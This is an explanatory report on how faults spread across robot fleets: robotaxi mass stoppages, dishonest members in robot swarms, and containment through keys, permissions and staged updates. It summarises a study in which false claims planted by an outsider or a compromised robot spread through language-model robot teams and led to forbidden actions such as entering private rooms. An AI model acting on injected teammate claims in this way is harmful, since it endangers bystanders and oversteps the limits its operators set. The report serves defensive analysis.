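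Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Blasting News reports that Waymo improved its ability to bring in extra staff during a crisis, though the company gave no numbers.

When cars ask fewer questions, remote workers have fewer chances to catch the driving software's mistakes. If the software misjudges one type of dark junction, every car may now make that mistake without a human check. Remote workers also make mistakes. Blasting News cites a case in which one told a Waymo to drive past a school bus whose warning lights were flashing.

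Information about power cuts doesn't help with other causes of simultaneous stops. About a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in holiday traffic in July 2026, some of them until their batteries ran out (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). In November the company paused its San Francisco service again, this time because several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Later that week it recalled its robotaxis for a software update, partly because they had trouble at junctions where people were directing traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*), as police had done during the blackout.

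### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at about 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). Early the next morning, police announced that nobody was hurt and that a preliminary investigation pointed to a system failure.

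At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic police officer quoted in a Reuters report in The Standard. Carscoops puts the number at around 200. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) gives the local fleet as over 1,000 cars in late 2024, so even the higher figure would be a minority. The rest may have been parked, or the failure may have affected only some of the fleet.

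Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars. Lu Guanggu, a passenger on an elevated section of a ring road, spent nearly two hours on a journey that usually takes 20 minutes. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Lu called customer service repeatedly without an answer. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car cited a network problem. The doors would open, but Lu stayed inside because of the fast-moving traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, which suggests it could still drive.

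One other passenger got through on the emergency button in about ten seconds and walked away from the car (FintecDaily, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026). Another found that the system kept hanging up, and called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (凤凰网, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). Human help ran short, as it had in San Francisco, but in Wuhan the shortage seems to have followed the stoppage instead of causing it.

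### Two accounts of the cause

The only official explanation so far is "system failure". On 2 April a Wuhan transport official promised to publish the findings. Regulators completed a safety review of the whole industry in late June, but by late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily wrote in September that Baidu still had not disclosed it. By then, Apollo Go had returned to parts of Wuhan after about four months.

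凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that made each car stop where it was. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software because many cars had stopped at the same time.

The other account is that Baidu's own engineers ordered the cars to stop, reportedly without authorization and to collect data while the cars were on the road. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, attributes this account to the investigation's preliminary findings. Carscoops gives the same explanation but attributes it to a single unnamed source.

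The automated message about the network fits the first account better, but a company might play the same message for almost any fault. The second account reportedly comes from the investigation, but nobody has confirmed it publicly. Either account would explain why so many cars stopped together, so the cause remains unsettled.

Prevention depends on which of these happened. If the cars lost contact with the cloud, they needed a better way to operate without it. If engineers sent a stop command, the connection worked, and the fleet needed a limit on how many occupied cars one command could stop.

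### Empty cars in an Atlanta cul-de-sac

Cars can also cause a problem together while driving normally. In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in northwest Atlanta, complained that empty Waymo cars kept driving in, turning round and leaving. The local station WSB-TV first reported the story, and ABC News also covered it in Bernabe's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026).

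One resident told WSB-TV that 50 Waymo cars had come through between 6 and 7 one morning, though this may count some cars more than once because they were circling. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* reports that video shows more than a dozen. A resident's child-safety sign in the road blocked the way into the cul-de-sac, and at one point eight cars were stuck trying to turn round.

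Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that its cars wait in busy areas so they can reach customers quickly, and that it had worked with its fleet partner to correct the routing. It did not explain why the cars went to that street or how many did. Most likely, one routing rule produced the same destination for many idle cars. It is unclear whether each car computed its own route or a central program sent them all there.

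The result was a nuisance, and parents worried about children walking to the school bus. The reports mention no injuries, so the Atlanta case is weak evidence of harm. It is good evidence, though, that a fleet can crowd one place when every car appears to be working.

### Overload, lost service and identical choices

| City | What the cars shared | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | A limited number of remote workers | Waited at junctions for an answer |
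| Wuhan | A cloud connection or a central command (disputed) | Stopped in traffic |
| Atlanta | Probably a routing rule | Drove into the same street |

The number of cars matters most when the failure is an overload of the staff who answer requests for help. Twenty staff can easily handle requests from ten cars, but beyond a certain point each additional car lengthens the wait for all the others. Losing a cloud service can stop a fleet of any size. Identical routing becomes a problem when more cars are near the same place than the street can hold.

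These differences affect what a company can learn from a small trial. Disconnecting one car from the cloud would show whether it stops in a traffic lane, but would not reveal a shortage of remote workers. One car turning round in a cul-de-sac would look harmless. A company can find such problems before they happen on the road only by simulating the full fleet or by testing its staff and servers with as many requests as the fleet would send.

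Operators also get more warning of some failures than others. In San Francisco, traffic lights had been failing for about five hours before the requests became too many to handle, and almost another hour passed before Waymo suspended its service, so an alert could have helped a great deal. If the Wuhan cars all lost their connection at once, an alert would have come after they had already stopped in traffic.

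### When a hundred cars play safe

Stopping is usually sensible when a single car can't handle a situation. It might hit someone if it drove on, and waiting delays the people behind it by a minute or two. Drivers can go around it, and a remote worker or recovery crew can deal with it quickly.

None of this holds when many cars stop together. Suppose a city has ten recovery crews, and each needs half an hour to remove a car. A single stranded car would be gone in half an hour, but clearing 100 would take five hours, and the average car would block the road for 2 hours 45 minutes. The total blocking time would be 550 times as long, with only 100 times as many cars. Some roads would also close completely, as in the Manhattan model.

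The stops may also come when more ambulances and fire engines are needed, because a blackout, flood or earthquake disrupts many cars at once and also causes more emergencies. San Francisco's fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day during the 24 hours around the blackout. A rule that compares the danger of driving on with the effects of one car's delay omits the harm to patients whose ambulances are held up by stopped cars.

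Philip Koopman, a self-driving car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said of the Waymo stalls after San Francisco's power outage, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem" (Mexico Business News, *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) similarly suggested that Apollo Go's "safe stop" might not have accounted for the effect of many cars stopping at once.

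Stopping can be safer than driving on, because a car that crosses a dark junction at the wrong moment can kill someone, and a city might reasonably accept a traffic jam to avoid that. But Zhu argues that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside instead of stopping in the lane, since they would have been less of a danger there to their passengers and to other traffic. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, told Reuters that companies should have to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

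### From accidents to attacks

These events show that a shared cause can affect many robots across a city at once. They don't show that an intruder could take over a robotaxi fleet, since nobody broke into one. The Wuhan case would come closest to showing that if engineers did order the cars to stop, because an intruder who first gained the same access could presumably send the same order.

Stopping cars is also much easier than directing them to carry out a task together. Nothing suggests that the Atlanta cars were working together, though they may have looked like a convoy.

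An attack could be worse than these accidents in some ways. Waymo was trying to get its cars off the road during the blackout, and an intruder might try to stop it from doing that. The Wuhan cars stopped after the evening rush hour, but an intruder could choose a busier time.

The lessons apply less directly to other robots, because a stopped robotaxi takes up part of a public road that thousands of people may need, while a stopped robot vacuum is in the way of only one household. The hospital delivery robots described earlier are a closer comparison.

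## Experiments on robot teams with faulty or dishonest members

The robotaxis in San Francisco, Wuhan and Atlanta depended on something central, such as remote staff or a routing rule. Robots that work as a team also depend on each other. A warehouse robot may choose its route using other robots' reports of blocked aisles, so one false report can redirect several machines. A Byzantine robot is a team member that may behave arbitrarily, including lying to the others. It may be broken, badly programmed or compromised, and its teammates usually can't tell which.

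Experiments on Byzantine (faulty or dishonest) robots involve whole teams, whereas the tests of spread between walking robots involved only two machines. Most of the Byzantine experiments are simulations, though, and the researchers decide in advance which robots will lie.

### How one liar shifts a shared decision

Suppose five robots measure the temperature of a storeroom and have no leader to combine their readings. Each robot sends its value to its neighbours, replaces it with an average of its own value and those it received, and repeats. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) gives the general form of this rule, which uses a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. If the network is connected and every robot is honest, all the robots approach the same number, a weighted average of their starting values.

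Suppose one of the five robots lies. A robot holding 12 receives 10, 11, 13 and 90. The mean of the five values is 27.2, more than double any honest reading. If all five robots hear each other and the liar keeps reporting 90, the four honest robots hold 27.2 after one round, 39.8 after two and about 82 after ten. The four agree with each other after every round, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, a comparison of ways for robot swarms to reach agreement, found that existing methods can easily fail when some members are Byzantine.

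### Ignoring the extremes

Resilient averaging limits the damage by ignoring extreme values. In W-MSR, the best-known version, the designers set F to the largest number of liars they expect. Each robot discards the F highest of the values above its own and the F lowest of those below it, then averages the rest with its own value. For example, if F = 1 and a robot holding 12 receives 10, 11, 13 and 90, it discards 10 and 90 and averages 11, 12 and 13 to get 12.

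The robot has also discarded an honest reading of 10 and still hasn't identified the liar, but it doesn't need to. If the liar reports 12.9 instead of 90, the robot discards the honest 13 and keeps the 12.9, but that value falls between two honest ones. The honest robots therefore end up within the range of their own starting values, as *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) explains. A liar can still pull the result towards one end of that range, which matters little if the honest readings run from 10 to 13 but a lot if they run from 10 to 40.

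The method also needs a well-connected network. For example, one group of five robots might hold the value 10 and another group of five the value 20, with each robot receiving values from everyone in its own group and one robot in the other. With F = 1, each robot discards the one outside value as an extreme, so the groups never agree, even if every robot is honest.

A sufficient condition for agreement is (2F + 1)-robustness. For any two non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group must contain a robot with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group. With F = 1, that means three outside neighbours. If all three report lower values than the robot's own, it discards one. Another may come from a liar, but that still leaves one honest outside value to influence the robot. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) gives a looser condition, roughly that the network must stay connected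 after any 2F robots fail. This is not enough, because the two groups of five would stay connected after any four failures and still never agree.

Even if every robot hears every other, (2F + 1)-robustness takes at least 4F + 1 robots, which is five for one liar and 41 for ten. If F is the maximum number of liars in the whole team, not just among each robot's neighbours, a different condition, (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness, is also sufficient. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) notes that such conditions are hard to check because the number of groupings grows rapidly with the size of the team. Twenty robots can form about 1.7 billion pairs of separate groups, and the network changes whenever the robots move. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, showed that fewer direct connections are enough if robots pass on values from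 more distant teammates, though those values may arrive late.

### Excluding liars from a swarm

Resilient averaging leaves a dishonest robot in the team. In the blocklist method of *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, each robot accuses teammates whose reports conflict with what it has observed, and the honest robots pass the accusations on.

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) instead made false reports cost robots digital tokens. Up to 24 small wheeled robots drove around a black-and-white tiled floor, less than two metres on each side, and estimated the share of white tiles, which was 25%. A robot had to pay tokens to submit an estimate, and earned tokens only if its estimate was close to the swarm's. The robots kept the accounts on a blockchain, a record that each robot stores and that a majority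 must agree on, so the swarm needed no central computer.

The liars always reported 0% and gradually ran out of tokens. With nine liars among the 24 physical robots, the swarm's median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. When a quarter of the robots lied, the error was more than 6.5 points with a plain average and less than 2.1 with the tokens. In simulations of up to 120 robots with a quarter lying, the error stayed below 3 points. The token system sometimes penalized honest robots too. In one simulated run, two of them submitted poor estimates before they had seen much of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens afterwards.

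Strobel and colleagues warned that smarter liars could get round their rules. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, confirmed this. The token rules accepted any estimate within 10 percentage points of the swarm's, so a liar that stayed 9 points below the swarm's estimate passed as honest and pulled the result towards zero. The rules also failed when half of the original swarm lied, because honest newcomers then looked like the outliers.

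Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a vote. Each robot uses its own method to list the members it suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. Newcomers must submit a minimum number of acceptable estimates before they can vote. The researchers tested minimums of one and ten in simulation, starting with 12 honest robots. They then added dishonest ones at intervals, plus two more each time the swarm removed a robot.

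With a minimum of ten, liars made up as much as 80% of the swarm at one point, but their share fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no new ones arrived. With a minimum of one, the liars voted out the honest robots and at times made up the whole swarm. Removing honest robots could also stall the blockchain, which stopped all further votes. Four demonstrations with eight physical robots went much like the matching simulations, but each combination of liar type and waiting period was run only once. The swarm also removed some honest robots under both settings, especially when the liars were subtle.

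Taking away a robot's tokens or vote keeps its false estimates out of the result but doesn't disable its motors, so the robot can still drive into a shelf.

### Disabling a robot that misbehaves

*RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer systems conference EuroSys, describes a system that stops the faulty or dishonest robot itself. The researchers had reviewed 34 published methods for coordinating robots and found that all of them had the same weakness, which is that the group acts on information from individual robots that the others can't easily verify.

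RoboRebound adds two small chips to each robot. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other between the main computer and the motors and radio. The chips cost about €3 each and run fixed programs of 106 and 145 lines, short enough for people to inspect closely. An intruder who takes over the main computer can't reprogram them. The design assumes the intruder has no time to open the robot and alter its electronics.

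The robots then check each other:

1. The chips keep a tamper-evident record of the sensor readings, messages and motor commands that pass through them.
2. Every few seconds, the robot sends its recent log to nearby robots.
3. Each of them feeds the logged readings and messages into a copy of the control program, which should produce exactly the commands in the log.
4. If the commands match, and the log agrees with the chips' record, the checking robot returns a token that soon expires.
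5. If the motor chip has too few valid tokens, it puts the robot into a safe mode, for example by disconnecting the motors.

To tolerate three compromised robots, designers require tokens from four different robots, so at least one token must come from an honest checker. Refusing to take part doesn't help a compromised robot, because its old tokens expire.

The resulting guarantee, called bounded-time interaction, is that a compromised robot can misbehave only until its tokens expire. Computer engineers often aim to keep a fault from ever having any effect, by running the same calculation on several machines and using the majority result. This works badly for robots because an intruder could compromise all the copies on one robot at once, and radio links to copies on other robots would be too slow for steering or balance.

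The weaker guarantee is still useful because robots take time to move. A compromised server can delete a database almost instantly, but a robot must first reach whatever it is going to hit. In the experiments, robots requested checks every four seconds, and tokens had to last longer than that. A cleaning robot moving at half a metre per second covers two metres in four seconds. The warehouse robots of Ocado, a British online grocer, can reach 8 metres per second and would cover 32 metres. The guarantee therefore suits slow robots with space around them. It would not protect someone standing beside a humanoid, which can fall on them in about a second.

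The system needs little computing power or bandwidth. With ten neighbours and an allowance for three compromised robots, it used at most 17.28% of the motor chip's computing capacity and 5.99% of the sensor chip's. In a simulated team of 25, each robot's log grew by about 0.8 kilobytes per second, so sending it to four checkers takes roughly 3.2 kilobytes per second, plus some overhead. In simulations of up to 324 robots, the load on each robot levelled off as the team grew, because each robot deals only with its neighbours.

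Gandhi and colleagues also simulated an attack on a team of 25 robots heading for a meeting point. One robot was compromised after 15 seconds and began broadcasting false positions for its teammates. Without RoboRebound, the others stayed away from the meeting point to avoid robots that weren't there, and had not reached it when the test ended after 150 seconds. With RoboRebound, the compromised robot soon lost its tokens and shut down, and the rest arrived. The system did not disable an honest robot in any simulation. The researchers measured the chips' workload on real hardware but did not test the defence on a physical team.

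RoboRebound doesn't suit every robot. Its chips are too slow for sensors that produce a lot of data, such as the laser scanners on many robotaxis. The control program must also always give the same output for the same input, which language-model planners often don't do. Because a robot without tokens stops, a radio failure could halt an entire honest team at once. This would resemble the Wuhan stoppage, if the cars there stopped because they lost contact with the cloud.

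### Teams that coordinate in sentences

Robots with language-model planners can send each other ordinary sentences. Resilient averaging does not apply to these messages, because a robot can't sort sentences from lowest to highest and discard the extremes.

In August 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, tested how false claims spread through such teams. They compared three ways of organizing communication:

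- **Peer-to-peer:** each robot has its own language model, and the robots decide what to do by messaging each other.
- **Draft plan:** a central model proposes a plan, and the robots then discuss it among themselves.
- **Planner feedback:** the robots send comments to a central model, which revises the plan. They do not message each other.

The simulated teams had three to nine members, mostly Unitree's four-legged Go2 robots. They patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital with private areas, escorted dangerous cargo, patrolled together with drones, and matched items to the robots that would carry them. The language models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3.

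Some tests had an outsider, who could only talk to one robot. Others had an insider, who controlled one robot and could send messages in its name. Neither could alter the models, the central planner or the software that moves the robots. The researchers ran each test with and without safety instructions for the robots.

In the peer-to-peer teams with safety instructions, 92.9% of the outsider's false claims entered the robots' own messages and influenced at least one other robot. Without the instructions, 96.7% did. A claim that spreads does not always lead to a forbidden action, such as leaving an assigned zone, filming in a private area or approving an invalid handover. The next table, based on the results of Huang and colleagues, shows the share of possible unsafe actions that the robots carried out, averaged across the three models.

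| Design and task | Outsider, with safety instructions | Outsider, without | Insider, with safety instructions | Insider, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer, first three tasks | 62% | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| Draft plan, patrol with drones | 88% | 98% | 40% | 78% |
| Planner feedback, patrol with drones | 14% | 33% | 25% | 75% |
| Draft plan, item matching | 23% | 33% | 37% | 63% |
| Planner feedback, item matching | 18% | 46% | 27% | 38% |

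The peer-to-peer teams had different tasks from the other two designs, so their higher rates in most columns may partly reflect easier targets. The draft-plan and planner-feedback teams had the same tasks, which makes comparing them fairer. The study's headline rate for planner feedback, 88.3%, comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo alone, on matching items without safety instructions, and is well above the three-model average of 46% for that case.

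Huang and colleagues attribute the spread to robots trusting teammates more than strangers. A robot may refuse a stranger's request but accept the same claim in a teammate's progress report. For example, a hospital robot might refuse a visitor's request to enter a private room, then go in because another robot reports that staff have approved it. Safety instructions raised the robots' average score for recognizing unsafe requests from 65.5 to 91.4 out of 100. The instructions worked less well on messages between robots because they did not require reports to include any proof.

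### Checking a claim before reusing it

A digital signature shows which robot sent a report, but a genuine robot can send a false one. Huang and colleagues therefore built a filter that checks each message before a robot or planner uses it. The filter looks up where the claim came from and whether there is evidence for it, such as a robot's own inspection or a verified record from the planner. If the evidence is missing, the filter still passes the message on, but adds a warning that the message does not prove the area is clear, the job is finished or anyone has given approval.

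The filter reduced the average violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%. It helped most against outsiders, whose success rate in the peer-to-peer warehouse patrol fell from 93.3% to 44.4%. It helped least against an insider in the draft-plan patrol, where the rate fell from 66.7% to 54.2%. An insider's messages come from an actual team member, so the filter has to rely on the evidence, and often there was none to check.

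The trial was small, with only Qwen3, one task for each design and three runs for each case, all with safety instructions. A rate of 36.6% is far too high for robots that carry dangerous cargo. Blocking every unsupported claim might lower it, but the robots would have to wait for confirmation of many true reports. The study gives no figures for how the warnings affect the work of an honest team.

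An honest report can also become false before a teammate acts on it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a humanoid that stumbles may be unable to follow the plan it has just sent its teammates. They recommend that robots check how old information is before acting on it, and that operators be able to trace where shared claims came from. Huang and colleagues similarly propose that each claim include its source, evidence, scope and age.

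### Putting one planner in charge

One central model could choose every robot's actions, with no messages between robots. Huang and colleagues left this design out because false claims can't pass directly from one robot to another in it. But a planner that can't see the whole building still has to rely on the robots' reports. If one robot falsely reports a blocked aisle, the planner may redirect all of them.

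A central planning model reduced harm in some tests but not in others. With planner feedback, an outsider in the patrol with drones caused 14% of the possible unsafe actions, compared with 88% when the robots discussed a draft plan among themselves. When the robots had no safety instructions, the planner made almost no difference against an insider (75% and 78%). In item matching, also without safety instructions, the outsider did more damage with the planner in charge than without it.

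A central planner thus shifts much of the problem to the reports it receives and to the planner itself. The attackers in the study could not compromise the planner directly. In a real fleet, anyone who did could command every robot, so the planner's accounts and keys would need strong protection. But a single planner also lets engineers check all incoming claims in one place instead of on every robot, which may be worth the risk for a team that often communicates with outsiders.

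### How far the results apply to real fleets

None of these experiments tested a dishonest member in a physical team of humanoids or robotaxis. The largest physical team, in the token study, had 24 small robots counting tiles. Huang and colleagues simulated at most nine robots and left tests on real teams to future work. Nguyen and colleagues found that physical experiments with several humanoids still rely largely on small models, and that nobody had tested the communication methods in their survey on a physical humanoid.

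A simulation can exaggerate the danger because real robots have noisy sensors and slow networks, and people may step in. With safety instructions, an outsider needed an average of about 39 exchanges to cause the maximum number of unsafe actions, which might give staff time to notice. But the first violation usually came much sooner, sometimes in the first exchange. The rates also count broken rules rather than injuries. A robot that leaves its patrol zone may harm nobody, and a separate safety controller might prevent some dangerous movements.

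The three language models are old by now; GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2023 and even Qwen3 from 2025. The choice of model clearly matters. With safety instructions and an insider, teams using GPT-4o carried out 29% of the possible unsafe actions on average, compared with 55% for Qwen3 and 78% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Teams using newer models may carry out fewer, but we can't tell from this study how many fewer. Old models also stay in use on cheap robots. Unitree's technical staff told the researchers that the Go2-Air robots then on sale in China used Qwen3.

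The access these attacks assume is fairly realistic. An outsider needs only to speak or write to one robot, and the Darknavy researchers in Shanghai took over a humanoid by talking to it. The insider attack requires control of a single robot, which the tests on Unitree robots showed an intruder can gain. It is less clear how many working fleets let robots coordinate through free-form messages. If a fleet manager assigns jobs in a fixed format, a false statement has far fewer ways to affect what the robots do.

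Resilient averaging, tokens, voting and RoboRebound also assume that the bad robots are few enough for the honest ones to outnumber or check them. This assumption matters more for coordinated harm, because a harmful update that reaches a whole fleet breaks it immediately. The robots' values and votes may then all agree, and each robot would pass a RoboRebound check because it did exactly what its program prescribes.

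## Keeping one compromised robot or key from reaching the fleet

Honest robots can outvote or check a few bad ones only while most of the fleet is honest. Operators can help keep most robots honest through containment, which limits how many robots a single fault or compromise can affect. A hypothetical company has 1,000 delivery robots, 50 in each of 20 hospitals. At first, every robot contains the same secret key, one staff account can command them all, and each update goes to the whole fleet at once. Anyone who obtains the key, the account or control of the update server may be able to affect all 1,000 robots.

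### Separate keys and narrow permissions

The company first gives each robot its own key, held in a security chip. The chip signs messages with the key without releasing it, so a thief who takes a robot apart should not be able to copy the key to another machine. An intruder who controls the robot's main computer can still get messages signed, but only as that robot. Separate keys would have removed one of the weaknesses behind the UniPwn flaw in Unitree's robots. Each of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots already has its own key, according to Sabouri.

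The type of key stored on the server also matters. Uptane, an open standard for secure vehicle updates, allows either asymmetric or symmetric keys. With an asymmetric key, the vehicle keeps a private half and the server stores a public half, which can check signatures but not create them. With a symmetric key, both hold the same secret. This makes the checks faster, but a break-in at the key server could mean replacing the keys in every vehicle. If the hospital fleet used symmetric keys, one theft from the server would again expose all 1,000 robots.

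Giving each robot its own key does little good unless each key's permissions are also narrow, as the Romo and Shark faults showed. Malwarebytes compares each vacuum's place in the cloud to a private inbox. If the hospital fleet's server lets each robot use only its own inbox, a stolen robot key exposes one robot instead of 1,000. A stolen supervisor's account that covers one hospital exposes 50 robots, and the thief can do less harm if the account can assign deliveries but not install software.

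Operators can also limit what each account can make a machine do. Waymo's remote staff give advice that the car's software can reject, according to a company letter quoted by Futurism. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 of these staff are on duty at any time, so there are many accounts to protect. Someone who stole an account should be able to mislead cars that ask for help, but not steer them directly. Bad advice can still be dangerous, as in the school bus case.

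Software that acts for staff needs the same limits. Sébastien Cano of the technology company Thales warned in Fortune (2026) that automated systems become an insider risk when companies trust them too quickly. An AI assistant that schedules deliveries in one hospital does not need an account that can command robots in the other 19.

### Credentials that expire

A stolen key is useful for as long as servers accept it. When Unitree added the missing ownership check for the G1 EDU, keys that someone had already copied kept working. The hospital company could have each robot use its permanent key only to obtain a credential that expires after 24 hours. Anyone who copied the credential would then have at most a day to use it.

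Short-lived certificates help less against an intruder who keeps the robot. A one-day certificate copied from a Shark vacuum would have expired long before SharkNinja fixed the flaw, but someone who still had the vacuum could have extracted each replacement.

Every robot also comes to depend on the service that renews the credentials. If robots renew 24-hour credentials every 12 hours, an outage starts to disable them after 12 hours and has disabled the whole fleet after 24. With one-hour credentials renewed every 30 minutes, the whole fleet would lose access within an hour. For delivery robots, a day is probably a better compromise than an hour, since the company can also cancel a credential when it notices a theft.

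### Dividing the network

Permissions control which commands a server accepts, but operators can also divide the network so that some machines can't exchange messages at all. If each hospital's robots have a separate network, a compromise that spreads over Wi-Fi reaches at most the 50 robots at that hospital. Dividing each hospital into five zones lowers that to ten. Amazon isolates its 39 cloud regions from each other, which limited the Shark flaw in the same way.

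Dividing a network can also block unwanted outside connections. Recorded Future advises companies to divide their networks and watch for data going to foreign addresses. A hospital that allowed connections only to a short list of servers would have cut off the hidden service in Unitree's Go1, even without knowing it existed. Blocking unwanted connections is harder when one server handles both unwanted reports and necessary updates, as seems to be the case with the G1.

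Even if the hospital's network is divided into zones, two robots from different zones can communicate by Bluetooth when they meet in a lift, and a robot with a mobile phone connection can bypass the network. The company would have to switch these radios off when they aren't needed, or keep robots from different zones apart.

### How a protected update works

The update server is harder to restrict, because its purpose is to change software on every robot. Uptane divides this power between two servers and several people. In the hospital fleet, an update would go through these steps:

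1. Several key holders sign a description of the new software. It includes a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Uptane's guide suggests requiring three of four keys for this step, and five of eight for the root keys, which can replace all the others.
2. Staff put the software and its signed description on the first server, the image repository. The signing keys stay offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe.
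3. The second server, the director, chooses which robot should install which version. It signs this instruction automatically with a key that it holds online.
4. The robot checks that both servers' signatures are valid and current, and that they describe the same file. It also checks that the software suits its hardware and is not older than the installed version.
5. The robot downloads the file, computes the hash again, and installs the software only if the two match.

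An intruder who takes over the director can choose among approved versions but can't add a harmful one, and the version check stops the intruder from reinstalling old software with known flaws. An intruder who takes over the image repository doesn't get the offline keys. The design assumes that an attacker may control either server but not both. Requiring more signatures from the director would not help, because an intruder there could use all its online keys.

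Some small controllers are too slow for the full check, so they verify only the director's signature. An intruder with the director's key and access to the vehicle's internal network could install harmful software on these controllers. If a robot's motor controllers worked this way, its weakest check would be on the parts that move it.

Expiry dates prevent another attack, in which someone keeps sending old but validly signed instructions so that a flaw is never repaired. Uptane's guide suggests that the director's instructions last about a day. The robot needs a trustworthy clock to check these dates. If someone set the clock far ahead, every signature would appear to have expired and the robot could not update.

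The standard does not cover harmful code inside a properly signed package, or break-ins to the computers where engineers build the software. Three people may sign a file without any of them inspecting it.

Recovery from a stolen key can be slow. If a director is compromised, the guide recommends that makers consider updating every vehicle by hand, partly so that someone can inspect it. If each robot took half an hour, ten technicians would need 50 hours each to update the hospital fleet.

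### Releasing to a small group first

A signature shows who approved an update, but not whether it works, so the company sends the update to ten robots first, then to 50, 250 and finally all 1,000. At each stage, a program monitors collisions, lost connections and failed deliveries. If these rise too far, the program halts the release and returns the updated robots to the previous version. If an update freezes every robot that installs it, this limits the failure to ten robots instead of 1,000. Installing updates while the robots are charging also keeps any that freeze from blocking a corridor.

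Reverting to the previous version conflicts with the rule against installing older software. One solution is to re-release the old program under a higher version number. The key holders can sign this release in advance. Another solution is for the robot to keep the old version ready until the new one has passed its checks.

Trials on small groups of robots reveal common faults but often miss rare ones. If a fault has a 1% chance of appearing in any one robot each day, a one-day trial on ten robots has only a 10% chance of finding it, while a three-day trial on 100 robots has a 95% chance. Even a long trial can miss a fault that appears only when the whole fleet is running, such as the queue for remote help in San Francisco. An intruder who wrote the update could also program it to behave normally until the last stage was over.

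### When a repair is urgent

While an update is being tested in stages, most of the fleet remains exposed to the flaw it is supposed to repair. Cloudflare, whose servers handle traffic for many websites, had this problem on 5 December 2025, when it was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw. Its engineers released the main change gradually, then found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. They switched the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

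This triggered an error that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of the company's traffic failed for about 25 minutes. The engineers had used the same kill switch safely before, but never on that type of rule.

Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident three minutes after the change went out, so a five-minute trial on a few servers would probably have revealed the fault. Cloudflare (2026) reports that the company now releases most settings changes in stages, as it already did with software. One of its systems went through more than 50 releases in a week, so staged release doesn't have to be slow. Robot operators should also release maps and routing rules in stages, because a bad rule can redirect a fleet without any new software.

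How quickly the company should release a security update depends on the risk that the update disables the robots and the risk that an intruder exploits the flaw before it is fixed. Suppose a staged release to the hospital fleet takes a week, while an immediate release has a 1% chance of disabling every robot. If an intruder has a 1% chance per day of exploiting the flaw across the fleet, waiting a week carries a risk of almost 7%, so an immediate release is safer. If the daily chance is below about 0.14%, the week's risk is below 1% and the staged release is safer. Both comparisons assume that the two outcomes are equally harmful and that nearly all the robots stay exposed until the end of the week.

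A company will rarely know either number. For an urgent repair, a reasonable compromise is to shorten the stages without skipping them, for example to 15 minutes on ten robots and an hour on 50. This would catch an update that fails immediately, but not a fault that takes longer to appear. Meanwhile, staff could switch off the vulnerable function, provided they have tested doing so beforehand.

### Extra approval for fleet-wide commands

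An intruder may not need new software. Paganini (2026) reported in *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* that on 11 March 2026, attackers wiped tens of thousands of employees' devices at the medical technology company Stryker without using malware. According to a source who spoke to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the attackers appear to have sent the command through Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage their computers and phones.

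SOCRadar cites a report that the attackers who targeted Stryker wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. They had reportedly taken over one administrator's account and used it to create another with wider powers. Stryker has not confirmed this sequence, and the attack did not affect its medical devices. But a robot fleet manager also lets one account send a command to many machines.

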